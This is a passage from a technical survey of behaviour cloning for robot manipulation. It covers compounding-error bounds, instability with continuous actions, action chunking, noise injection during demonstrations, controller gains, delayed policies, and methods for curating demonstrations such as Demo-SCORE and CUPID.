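Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the amplification comes from the choice of distance. They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra log loss over a whole trajectory, which is what cloning minimises. On this measure, the cloned policy is worse than the best policy in the class by only a constant factor plus a term that grows with $T$ but shrinks with more demonstrations. The results are compatible because, in the bit-string example, every policy in the class has a KL divergence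 of at least 0.31, so none is good by this measure.

The Hellinger distance seems the better guide to lost reward in such cases. A KL divergence of 0.31 guarantees only that the policy loses at most about 40% of the maximum reward. But the policy with $\theta = 0$ differs from the demonstrator in only one context in 10,000, so it can lose at most 0.01%.

Sometimes even the best policy in the class is far from the demonstrator, so a guarantee relative to that policy is of little use. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives an example in which the demonstrator favours the first and last actions on a numbered list, while every policy in the class must have a preference that steadily rises or falls along the list.

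The demonstrator's choices can also be far more complicated than the task. A simple rule may separate good ways of picking up a mug from bad ones, even if a teleoperator's preferences among equally good grasps follow no simple pattern. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that maximum likelihood can fail here. The class of policies that might have produced the recordings can be infinite even when the class of possible success rules is small. Assuming that the demonstrator is equally likely to choose any correct answer makes the policy class small, but the real demonstrator may then fall outside it.

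### Copying a demonstrator without the slips

All these bounds compare the clone with the demonstrator as recorded. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which random noise replaces a good expert's action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the learner has to match the expert without the noise. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed for offline learning then grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly.

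Suppose any slip takes the arm off its path permanently. With $T = 500$ and a 1% chance of slipping at each step, about one demonstration in 150 reaches the last step on the correct path. With a 5% chance, about one in 140 billion does, so the recordings would contain almost no information about how to finish the task. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if the learner can query the same noisy expert in the situations it reaches, the amount of expert data it needs grows only polynomially with $T$.

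### Actions that are nearly right

The Hellinger distance doesn't account for how close two different trajectories are. That suits actions such as words or button presses. But if a joint speed can take any value, a clone will almost never reproduce a deterministic demonstrator's action exactly. The distance then stays at its maximum of 2 even when every action is only slightly off, and the bounds above guarantee nothing.

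Many robot models avoid the problem by dividing each action's range into bins and predicting the bin. This introduces a rounding error that more demonstrations cannot remove. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with $T$ if the physical system damps small deviations and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. Without such conditions, errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially.

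### When the same action has a different effect

Like the quadratic bound, these guarantees do not cover external shift. A heavier mug or a worn motor, for example, changes the effect of an action, and the policy may then reach states that appear in no recording. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, let the policy stop when the demonstrations no longer determine what to do. Their learner has full demonstrations from the training environment and recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show the states but not the actions. Its policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

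Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with all the policies that agree with every demonstration. It picks one to act and a small group of others as validators. At each step, the acting policy continues only if every validator would take the same action. A disagreement means the demonstrations are compatible with two different actions, so they don't determine which is right. The algorithm uses the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that would disagree in time. To limit late disagreements to 5% of those recordings on average, 20 validators are enough, regardless of task length or policy class size.

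For deterministic policies, given $n$ recordings from each environment, the rate of stopping in training and the excess cost before stopping, as a share of the maximum total cost, are both at most about $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$. With the earlier figures of $\ln|\Pi| = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is about 3%, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 0.1% when the environment stays the same. If even the best policy in the class departs from the expert in a share $\Delta$ of runs, both bounds increase by about $\sqrt{\Delta}$.

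Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments, with 30 demonstrations each and an expert that took over whenever the policy stopped. When they made a pendulum 40% heavier, the combination closed 99.8% of the gap between the cloned policy and the expert, and the policy stopped in only 2.4% of runs with the original pendulum. The combination closed 98%, 89% and 61% of the gap in three Atari games switched to harder modes, and 51% with a two-legged walker whose motors had lost 60% of their torque.

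Carefully choosing the validators clearly helped only with the pendulum. In the other four environments, a random group of the same size did about as well. Training the validators to disagree with the acting policy in the new environment mattered more for the walker, where validators without this training closed only 16% of the gap. The method did little when the change left the robot in familiar-looking states. For example, it closed none of the gap after a single shove at the start of a run.

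It also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the robot is deployed there. Nothing limits how often the policy stops in that environment, so after a large change it may stop in nearly every run and leave the task to the expert.

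## Why can errors grow exponentially when actions are continuous?

Since a policy with continuous actions is almost always slightly off, the outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

A toy system, with a single number as its state, shows how they can grow. Let $x_t$ be the gripper's distance from the demonstrated path at step $t$, let $u_t$ be the action, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t$$

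In this system, a deviation shrinks by 10% per step if the policy does nothing. The expert always chooses $u = 0$ and starts on the path, so $x = 0$ in every recording. Suppose training produces the policy $u = 0.3x$. It fits the recordings perfectly, because $0.3 \times 0 = 0$, but in use it turns the system into $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t$. A deviation of 0.001 becomes about 9 after 50 steps, whereas with no action it would have shrunk to about 0.000005. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because $x$ would be zero in all of them.

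In this example, a learner that prefers the simplest rule would choose $u = 0$ and be safe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that no such preference works for every system.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

Their learner has $n$ demonstrations from a smooth, deterministic expert. It doesn't know how actions change the state, and it cannot practise or ask questions. The system itself is as benign as possible. For any two runs with states $x_t, x'_t$ and actions $u_t, u'_t$,

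$$\lVert x_t - x'_t\rVert \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\rho$ is less than 1. Any difference in the starting point or in an action therefore fades by a factor of $\rho$ per step. In the toy system, $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. A system with this property is *open-loop stable*. If the property holds while the expert is in control, with $u$ as a disturbance added to the expert's actions, the system is *closed-loop stable* under the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues assume both.

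They construct a family of such tasks in which a learner can predict the expert's actions on the expert's own states with a small total error $\varepsilon_n$ that falls as $n$ grows. But any learning method that produces a "simple" policy has an excess cost of at least about $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling, on at least one task in the family. A policy is simple if its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary neural network trained on squared error is usually simple in this sense.

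The factor $1.05^T$ doubles about every 14 steps. If $\varepsilon_n$ is proportional to $1/n$, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the bound fixed also doubles with every 14 steps added to the task. The result's assumptions restrict the form of the policy rather than the training method, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded costs as well as recorded actions.

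The proof relies on two systems that no learner can distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Setting the construction's one free parameter to 0.4 gives the systems below, where the state is $(x, y)$ and the action is $(u, v)$.

| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.4x + 0.6y + u$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y + v$ |
| System B | $-0.9x + 0.6y + u$ | $0.2y + v$ |

Systems A and B both settle to zero when no action is applied. In the demonstrations, the expert chooses $u = -0.6y$ and $v = 0$, which keeps $x$ at zero while $y$ decays. The demonstrations from A and B are identical.

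The demonstrations determine how a policy should respond to $y$ but not to $x$. Near zero, a smooth policy that fits them therefore has the form $u = -0.6y + ax$ for some number $a$. The $y$ terms cancel, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1.4 + a$ in system A and by $-0.9 + a$ in system B. The deviation shrinks in A only if $a$ is between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and in B only if $a$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no value of $a$ shrinks it in both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, the deviation grows by 15% per step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches about 1 after 50 steps.

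Ignoring $x$ ($a = 0$) is safe in B but makes the deviation grow by 40% per step in A. System A was stable on its own only because $x$ and $y$ limited each other's growth, and the expert's response to $y$ cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$.

The construction also needs a way to make the learner's $x$ nonzero, so the full version adds an opening step in which the expert brings $x$ to zero with an action that depends on the starting state in a complicated way. With finitely many demonstrations, the learner can only approximate that action, and the later steps magnify the small error that remains. If the system were known, the learner could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep that system stable.

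### Why exact agreement is out of reach

These results are consistent with the bounds that grow with $T$ or $T^2$ and with the log-loss guarantee. All of these count every disagreement with the expert, however small, so they allow the maximum loss when actions are continuous.

More data does not necessarily make exact agreement more likely. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner estimating a function on $[0, 1]$, with slope never more than 1, from $n$ exact samples. The typical error falls to about $1/n$, but in the worst case the probability of getting the value at a new point exactly right stays at zero.

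A guarantee based on the size of the errors needs stability instead. If the system is stable with the learned policy in control, the excess cost is at most

$$\frac{C\,(2+L)}{1-\rho}$$

times the policy's total error on the expert's states, where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. This factor does not depend on the length of the task. But demonstrations that never leave the path cannot reveal whether a policy has this property, as the toy system shows.

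### Unstable systems and varied demonstrations

Some systems are unstable without constant correction. A walking robot, for example, would fall over. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of about $2^T\varepsilon_n$, again up to a ceiling, when the state has enough dimensions. At that rate, an error grows about a millionfold in twenty steps. The bound applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including methods that produce policies with memory or complex randomness.

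Better data can prevent this growth. Suppose the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's states at each step are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a line. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a smooth cloned policy has a small enough error, its excess cost is at most proportional to $T$ times that error, plus a term for states near the edge of the region. In the toy system, if the recorded $x$ varied between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the policy $u = 0.3x$ would no longer fit the recordings.

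### Plain cloning and its alternatives in simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a stable system similar to the one in their proof, with runs of about 30 steps. As a plain cloned policy trained, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell, but its performance when run on the system got worse. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by refining random noise in several stages, performed better. Executing its actions in groups of four or eight improved performance further, and the error no longer grew exponentially. Purely random actions caused larger errors at first but smaller errors by the end than any learned policy, because they did not react to the deviation and so could not amplify it. The researchers designed the system to be hard, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the failure but not how often it occurs on real robots.

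The diffusion policy's advantage is surprising here because people usually choose such policies to copy demonstrators who do the same task in several ways, and this expert had only one way. A simpler example suggests how randomness can help. Suppose a system multiplies $x$ by either 1.5 or $-1.5$, using the same number at every step, and the policy doesn't know which. If the policy tosses a coin at each step to choose between $u = 1.5x$ and $u = -1.5x$, it cancels the deviation half the time, and $x$ then stays at zero. Otherwise the deviation triples. After ten steps, only about one run in 1,000 still has a deviation, but it is very large. If the loss for each run is capped, the average loss stays low. Simple policies cannot do this, because the size of the random part has to depend on $x$.

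### Action chunking

In *action chunking*, a policy predicts several future actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before it observes again. Most current VLAs work this way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) proves that action chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially in an open-loop stable system. Control engineers traditionally advise against acting without feedback, though, since the robot cannot respond to anything that happens between observations.

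Suppose the policy in the toy system outputs ten actions at a time, $0.3x$ followed by nine zeros. The first action makes the deviation 20% larger, and the system then shrinks it by 10% at each of the next nine steps, so less than half of the original deviation is left after all ten. After 50 steps, a deviation of 0.001 has shrunk to about 0.00002, compared with 9 for the policy that reacts at every step.

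This would not work with every chunk. If all ten actions were $0.3x$, with $x$ taken from the start of the chunk, each chunk would multiply the deviation by 2.3. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that each chunk lists the actions the policy would take in some imagined system that it would stabilise. The imagined system does not have to resemble the real one. It only ensures that the planned corrections fade over the chunk.

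Under this assumption, if the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants. The guarantee holds only if the robot executes the full chunk. It does not apply to a policy that predicts ten actions but executes only the first, because that policy still reacts at every step.

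Many robot arms meet the stability condition because of their low-level controllers. The policy outputs a target position and the controller drives the arm towards it, so a slightly wrong target leads to a slightly wrong position. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated task of hanging a tool on a stand, using 100 demonstrations. Executing longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead had only a small effect. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

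The expert in the tool-hanging task was a deterministic policy with access to the full state, so human habits cannot account for the benefit there. With human demonstrators, other mechanisms also contribute, such as a better fit to people's delayed reactions, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

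### Noise during the demonstrations

For systems that are not open-loop stable, the training data have to change. DART, a method Laskey and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. DART collects data in rounds and adjusts the noise each time to resemble the errors of the policy learned so far.

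Zhang and colleagues show that a simpler version is enough in theory. It uses noise of a fixed size, the same in every direction, and collects all the data at once. The robot carries out the noisy action, but the recording stores the expert's intended action. If the noise in the toy system has a standard deviation of 0.01, $x$ varies by about 0.02. The recorded expert action is then 0 where the policy $u = 0.3x$ would output 0.006, so training can detect and correct the error.

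The guarantee requires that the system be closed-loop stable under the expert, and that the expert, the learned policy and the system's response all be smooth. When half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the total squared deviation is at most about $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared error on the recordings, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Larger noise therefore tightens the bound, up to a limit set by the smoothness. The clean half matters because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system, so a policy trained only on noisy runs may be inaccurate on the path the expert would normally take.

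Noise in the actions also makes the recorded states vary most in the directions that a policy's mistakes can disturb most, because the noise and the mistakes both affect the state through the actions.

In HalfCheetah, policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with DART or DAgger, although the expert never saw the learned policy's attempts. With noise that changed each action by about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to 1, training on the expert's intended actions improved performance, while training on the noisy actions failed badly. The experts were themselves trained policies, so their intended actions were always available. A person teleoperating a real arm would have to correct for the disturbances while working, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for delicate manipulation.

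### Perturbing existing recordings

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, alter recorded observations, as Pomerleau did, but for robot arms and without having to calculate the correction. Their method, PARS, slightly changes the robot's reading of its own joints and gripper in a recorded observation, as if the arm had strayed. The policy then predicts 20 actions. Training on the altered observation compares only the last ten with the demonstration, so the policy can use the first ten to return to the path.

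The usual approach also alters the observation but keeps all 20 original actions as the target, which teaches the policy to ignore the disturbance. Park and Lee compared the two approaches on 51 simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. The figures are average success rates.

| Policy type | Ordinary training | All 20 actions as target | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with chunking (ACT) | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
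| Flow-based policy | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Diffusion policy | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |

The true gain may be smaller, because the PARS figures use the best perturbation setting for each task. But Park and Lee also found direct evidence of recovery when they gave the policies observations from runs that had gone off course. Without PARS, the predicted motions generally moved further from the demonstrated arm positions. With PARS, four of the six policy types moved closer, and the other two, both diffusion-based, drifted less.

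PARS changes only the robot's own state and leaves the scene as recorded. A policy can learn from it how to return the arm from a slightly wrong position, but not what to do after the arm knocks over a mug.

In the same tasks, plain cloning of one action at a time succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, and the best of five methods designed to make single-step cloning more robust reached 9.8%. The policies in the table executed all 20 actions before observing again. The comparison therefore fits Zhang and colleagues' account of chunking, although the policies also differed in other ways.

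### Softer controllers

The low-level controller also affects how much damage a wrong action does. It typically sets the motor torque, apart from a term for gravity, to

$$\tau = K_p\,(\text{target} - \text{position}) - K_d\,(\text{velocity})$$

The two constants are the controller's *gains*. A high stiffness $K_p$ pulls the joint hard towards the target, and a high damping $K_d$ resists fast movement. Engineers usually choose the gains to suit the task, with a stiff controller for precise work and a soft one for contact with objects.

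Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, argue that the gains should suit the learning method instead. They took the same simulated motions and calculated the targets that would produce them under each combination of gains, so the policies learned from nearly identical states with different action labels. Cloning worked best with soft, heavily damped controllers. In 1,297 box-pushing trials with 12 operators, such gains did not make teleoperation less efficient. The robot datasets that Bronars and colleagues examined appear to come mostly from stiff controllers.

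*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) gives a theory of this effect. If the policy's errors are independent from step to step, the variance of the position error in a simple one-joint model is proportional to $K_p/(2K_d)$. A soft, heavily damped joint moves only a little towards each wrong target before the next one arrives, so the errors partly average out. In a simulation with the same random errors under every controller, the position left the permitted range in 1% of runs with the soft, heavily damped controller and in 75% with the stiff, lightly damped one. Errors that are always in the same direction don't average out, and the joint eventually reaches the wrong target whatever the gains.

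Seo also trained policies to pick up a can in simulation. An attempt counted as a failure if the arm's joints strayed too far from the expert's path. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Controller | Validation loss | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, high damping | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, high damping | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, low damping | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, low damping | 0.270 | 89.3% |

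The policies with the lowest validation loss, which is the error on held-out demonstrations, failed most often. Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on this loss multiplied by how much the controller amplifies errors, so ranking the controllers by loss alone can give the wrong order. Part of the difference in loss may just reflect scale. A soft controller needs a more distant target to produce the same force, so its policy has to predict larger numbers.

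### Why validation loss can pick the wrong policy

Validation loss can also be misleading when the controller, the data and the labels are all the same. In the toy system, the policy $u = 0.3x$ has a validation loss of zero, but the state ends up at about 9. A policy that always outputs $u = 0.01$ has a higher loss, but the state never moves further than 0.1.

*Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (Zhang, Shah et al., 2026) gives the general form of this for linear systems. Validation loss weights an error in each direction by how much the *demonstrator's* states vary in that direction, while the loss when the learned policy is run weights it by how much the *policy's* own states vary. An error in a direction where the demonstrator's states hardly vary therefore adds almost nothing to the validation loss, but it may cause the policy's states to vary in that direction.

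DoPr is a proposal to address this through the optimizer, the procedure that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to the network's parameters. With standard optimizers such as Adam, the network learns slowly in directions where a layer's inputs vary little. DoPr first rescales the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' covariance, so that the network learns these directions about as fast as the others, and then passes the result to a standard optimizer.

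Adding DoPr to each of four standard optimizers raised the final reward on a simulated humanoid, but did not consistently lower the training or validation loss. It also raised the best success rate in two simulated manipulation tasks, although the training loss was the same or worse. For a language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on worked mathematics problems using AdamW, a variant of Adam, higher learning rates lowered the validation loss but reduced accuracy on a test of school mathematics. With DoPr, lower validation loss generally went with higher accuracy.

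DoPr still depends on some variation in the demonstrations. If $x$ is zero in every recording, as in the toy system, the gradient contains no information about how to respond to $x$, so rescaling the gradient does not help.

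## What biases do demonstrators bring, and what do they do to the learner?

The remedies so far bring the learned policy closer to the demonstrator. The owner of the kitchen cares about a different comparison, between what the robot does and what it should have done. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the owner intended, and let $J$ be the expected reward by the owner's own standard. The robot's shortfall then splits into two terms:

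$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^E)}_{\text{intended minus demonstrated}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^E) - J(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{demonstrated minus learned}}$$

Suppose the intended policy leaves every mug safely on the shelf, the teleoperator does so in 95% of attempts, and the cloned policy does so in 80%. The teleoperator falls 5 percentage points short of the intended policy, and the cloned policy falls 15 points short of the teleoperator. Compounding-error theory bounds only the 15-point gap. More demonstrations from the same teleoperator may reduce that gap, but not the 5-point one.

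The second term can be negative. If the teleoperator's hand shakes at random and the policy learns the average movement, the policy may do better than the teleoperator. The first term can go unnoticed. If the developers count any mug on the shelf as a success, a teleoperator who leaves every mug jutting over the edge gets a perfect score.

The common biases in demonstrations affect the two terms differently.

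| Bias | Intended minus demonstrated | Demonstrated minus learned |
|---|---|---|
| Only smooth successes, few recoveries | No effect | Larger, because the policy has no recoveries to copy |
| The same poor action every time | Larger | Little effect, because the habit is easy to copy |
| Different actions in the same situation | Little effect if they all work | Larger, especially with few demonstrations |
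| Strategies that work for the person but not for the robot alone | No effect, because the demonstrations succeed | Larger |
| Pauses and other actions that depend on memory | Little effect, apart from lost time | Larger if the policy cannot observe what the action depends on |

### Consistent actions and varied situations

Developers often try to record as many different situations as possible, so that the policy is less likely to meet an unfamiliar one. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) argues that the demonstrator's actions matter as much as the situations. It defines a dataset's quality, for a given learning method, by how closely the states the resulting policy visits match those the demonstrator visits. This definition covers only the second term.

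Their main bound is

$$D\big(d(\hat{\pi}), d(\pi^E)\big) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t(\hat{\pi})}\Big[D\big(\hat{\pi}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi^E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $d_t(\hat{\pi})$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when the learned policy is in control. Early disagreements count for more, as before, but this bound counts them in the states the learned policy reaches instead of the demonstrator's. A demonstrator can therefore help in two ways, by acting predictably and by covering the states that the policy is likely to reach.

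These two aims can conflict. A teleoperator who tries a new approach every time covers more positions, but the recordings may contain only one or two examples near each position, and those may show different actions. Belkhale and colleagues separated the effects by adding random noise to scripted experts in two ways. *System noise* disturbs the robot's movement after the expert has chosen an action, so the expert meets more situations and still records a sensible action in each. *Policy noise* changes the expert's action, and the recording contains the changed action. They compared the two kinds of noise at levels that spread the states equally widely.

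In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, system noise improved the cloned policy until it spread the demonstrations too thinly, after which success fell. With 200 demonstrations, policies cloned from data with policy noise did only moderately worse than those cloned from data with system noise, because the errors largely averaged out. With 50, they did much worse. This fits what Zhang and colleagues later found, that noisy movements help only if the recording keeps the expert's intended action.

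Belkhale and colleagues also measured action variance in existing human datasets for the same task. Action variance here means how much the recorded actions differ between nearby states.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Length in steps | Action variance | Success of the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proficient operator | 200 | 150 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Better operators | 100 | 190 | 0.062 | 36% |
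| Average operators | 100 | 250 | 0.099 | 12% |
| Worse operators | 100 | 350 | 0.061 | 2% |

The proficient operator recorded twice as many demonstrations as each of the other groups, so it is fairer to compare only those other groups, where success fell from 36% to 2%. Success falls as demonstrations get longer, but it does not track action variance, which is lowest for the worst group. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that the operators in that group picked up the nut by different parts instead of by its handle. Their measure compares actions one step at a time and apparently misses such differences in the overall plan. State variety did not track success either.

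### Judging demonstrations by the robot's own attempts

The robot's successes and failures might show which demonstrations are harmful when the recordings alone do not. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting a spoon in a rack. Some people pick the spoon up by the edge of its bowl, or lift it high above the rack and drop it in. Both methods can work for a person at the controls, but a policy that copies them may let the spoon slip or miss the rack. All the demonstrations in the paper's datasets succeed, so, measured by success, the first term is zero and the second accounts for all the robot's failures.

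Demo-SCORE trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several stages of training. It then trains small classifiers to tell from the robot's state whether an attempt succeeded. Because a classifier can easily learn quirks of the policy at one stage, Demo-SCORE keeps the classifier that does best on attempts from the last stage. It applies this classifier to every state in each demonstration, discards demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's attempts, and trains a new policy on the rest.

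Filtering demonstrations with Demo-SCORE raised average success on the square-nut task from 79.9% to 94.4% across six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. Keeping every demonstration and adding the robot's own successful attempts gave 88.2%. Filtering also raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points on four real tasks with 40 to 120 demonstrations each, and from 0% to 20% on a longer task that ended with delivering a cup of jellybeans. The removed demonstrations mostly approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap, problems that a person reviewing the recordings could easily have missed.

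Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the effect of each demonstration more directly. Let $I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$ be the change in the log-probability of action $a'$ in state $s'$ if training gave slightly more weight to the recorded step $(s,a)$. An *influence function* estimates this from gradients, without retraining the policy. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

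where $\tau$ is one of the robot's attempts and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and $-1$ for a failure. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely.

In one real-world task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and repositioned it first in the rest. Agia and colleagues then redistributed the weight in the bin, a change that the robot could not see and that made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed in every trial. After CUPID used 25 attempts with the altered bin to select demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Demo-SCORE could not help because it needs some successful attempts to learn from.

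Two methods that favour consistent demonstrations also failed in this task. The pick-up demonstrations varied more, so these methods rated them as lower quality and kept too many sliding demonstrations. A consistent demonstrator is easier to copy but may still be using a poor strategy. A person sliding the altered bin would presumably have struggled too, so the weight change also increased the first term.

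The two studies seem to disagree about whether discarding demonstrations helps on the square-nut task, probably because their datasets differed. Chen and colleagues got better results by discarding between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, but they had deliberately mixed in scripted strategies that a classifier could pick out. Agia and colleagues used demonstrations from people of varying skill and found that removing almost any of them made the policy worse. In a simple lifting task, by contrast, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result. Discarding demonstrations also narrows the range of situations covered, so Chen and colleagues recommend it for the final stage of training but not for pretraining.

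Large-scale pretraining does not seem to remove the need for this selection. Agia and colleagues selected demonstrations using small single-task policies, and found that $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model, did better when fine-tuned on those demonstrations than on the unselected data.

### Pauses and memory

Some habits are hard to copy because they depend on something the policy cannot observe. Suppose the teleoperator closes the gripper around the mug and then waits a second to make sure the grip is firm. The image hardly changes during that second, so the decision to lift depends on how long the teleoperator has waited. A demonstrator is *Markovian* if the current observation determines the action or its probabilities, and *non-Markovian* if the action also depends on the past or on memory.

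If the wait always lasts ten steps, the recordings contain ten examples of waiting for every one of lifting, all with almost the same image. A policy that sees only the current image therefore learns to wait with probability 10/11 at each step. Its average wait is ten steps, the same as the demonstrator's, but it lifts immediately in 9% of attempts and is still waiting after 30 steps in about 6%. If it always takes the most likely action, it never lifts the mug. More demonstrations would not help, because no policy that sees only the current image can match this demonstrator, which violates the realizability assumption.

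A policy that outputs chunks of actions can reproduce the pause. Given an image from just before the pause, it can output ten waits followed by a lift. This is a possible explanation for why action chunking works, separate from Zhang and colleagues' stability theory. Two studies from 2026 tested this explanation.

### Acting on older observations

Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, which has 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The policies predict 20 actions from one observation, so their errors on held-out demonstrations show how well an observation predicts each later action. The observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier best predicted a person's action, and every earlier observation less than 18 steps old predicted it better than the current one. If the demonstrators had responded only to the current state, and the current observation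 had shown that state fully, an older observation could not have contained more information about their action.

Pauses account for some of this. In a drawer-opening task, the current observation predicted actions about as well as an older one except around step 80, when the demonstrator had reached the handle and waited before pulling.

The researchers then tested *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step, as an ordinary policy does, but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They never commit the robot to a sequence of actions, so they should do worse than chunking if chunking helps because of that commitment. The table gives success rates, with the best chunk length and the best fixed delay for each row.

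| Tasks | No delay, one action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Two-arm transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, delay alone did better than chunking. Better imitation of human memory could not fully explain this, because across the 90 tasks, how much older observations improved prediction had little correlation with how much chunking improved success. But this comparison may understate the role of memory, since the drawer pause affects too few steps to change the average prediction error much, yet can determine whether the attempt succeeds.

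Lazzati and colleagues argue that delay also reduces compounding error, because a delayed policy acts on older observations, made when it had had less time to drift. They consider smooth, deterministic systems in which a policy that reacts at every step can lose about $2^T$ times its prediction error. With a delay or chunk of $k$ steps, the loss is at most about $(k+1)^{T/k}$ times the error, if the policy can predict the demonstrator's actions equally well that far ahead. For $T = 100$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to 26 billion with $k = 10$ and to 2,601 with $k = 50$, so the guarantee is useful only when the delay is a large share of the task.

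The earlier toy system shows the difference between delay and chunking. Suppose the policy $u = 0.3x$ does nothing for ten steps and then always uses the value of $x$ from ten steps earlier. The deviation eventually grows by about 6% per step instead of 20%, and after 50 steps an initial deviation of 0.001 grows to about 0.008 instead of 9. Delay slows the growth but doesn't stop it, whereas the chunk of one correction followed by nine zeros made the deviation shrink.

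### Implicit ensembling

On the last three tasks in the table, a fixed delay gave only part of the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. A network that learns to output chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, the previous one, and earlier ones. It therefore contains several predictors, of which a fixed delay uses only one.

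To test this, they chose the delay at random at each step, which uses all the predictors without executing a chunk. As the last column shows, success was close to or higher than with chunking. On three real tasks with 50 trials each, a fixed delay did better than no delay but generally worse than chunking, while random delays did at least as well as chunking.

The analogy with an ensemble is incomplete. If random delays helped only by cancelling errors, averaging the predictions from the different observations should work too. Averaging did lower the error on held-out demonstrations, but it reached only 42.2% in the tool-hanging task, compared with 71.8% for random delays. The randomness itself seems to matter, and the theory does not yet explain why.

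A real ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained networks, succeeded more often than a single network using chunks. Success rose from 12.6% to 41.5% on two-arm transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on tool hanging.

These results come from robots that receive 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies could not match chunking, although they improved greatly when they output blocks of five actions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people correct their movements by sight only about 2 to 10 times per second, so at the higher rate many consecutive recorded actions would belong to a single human decision.

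### Experts with and without memory

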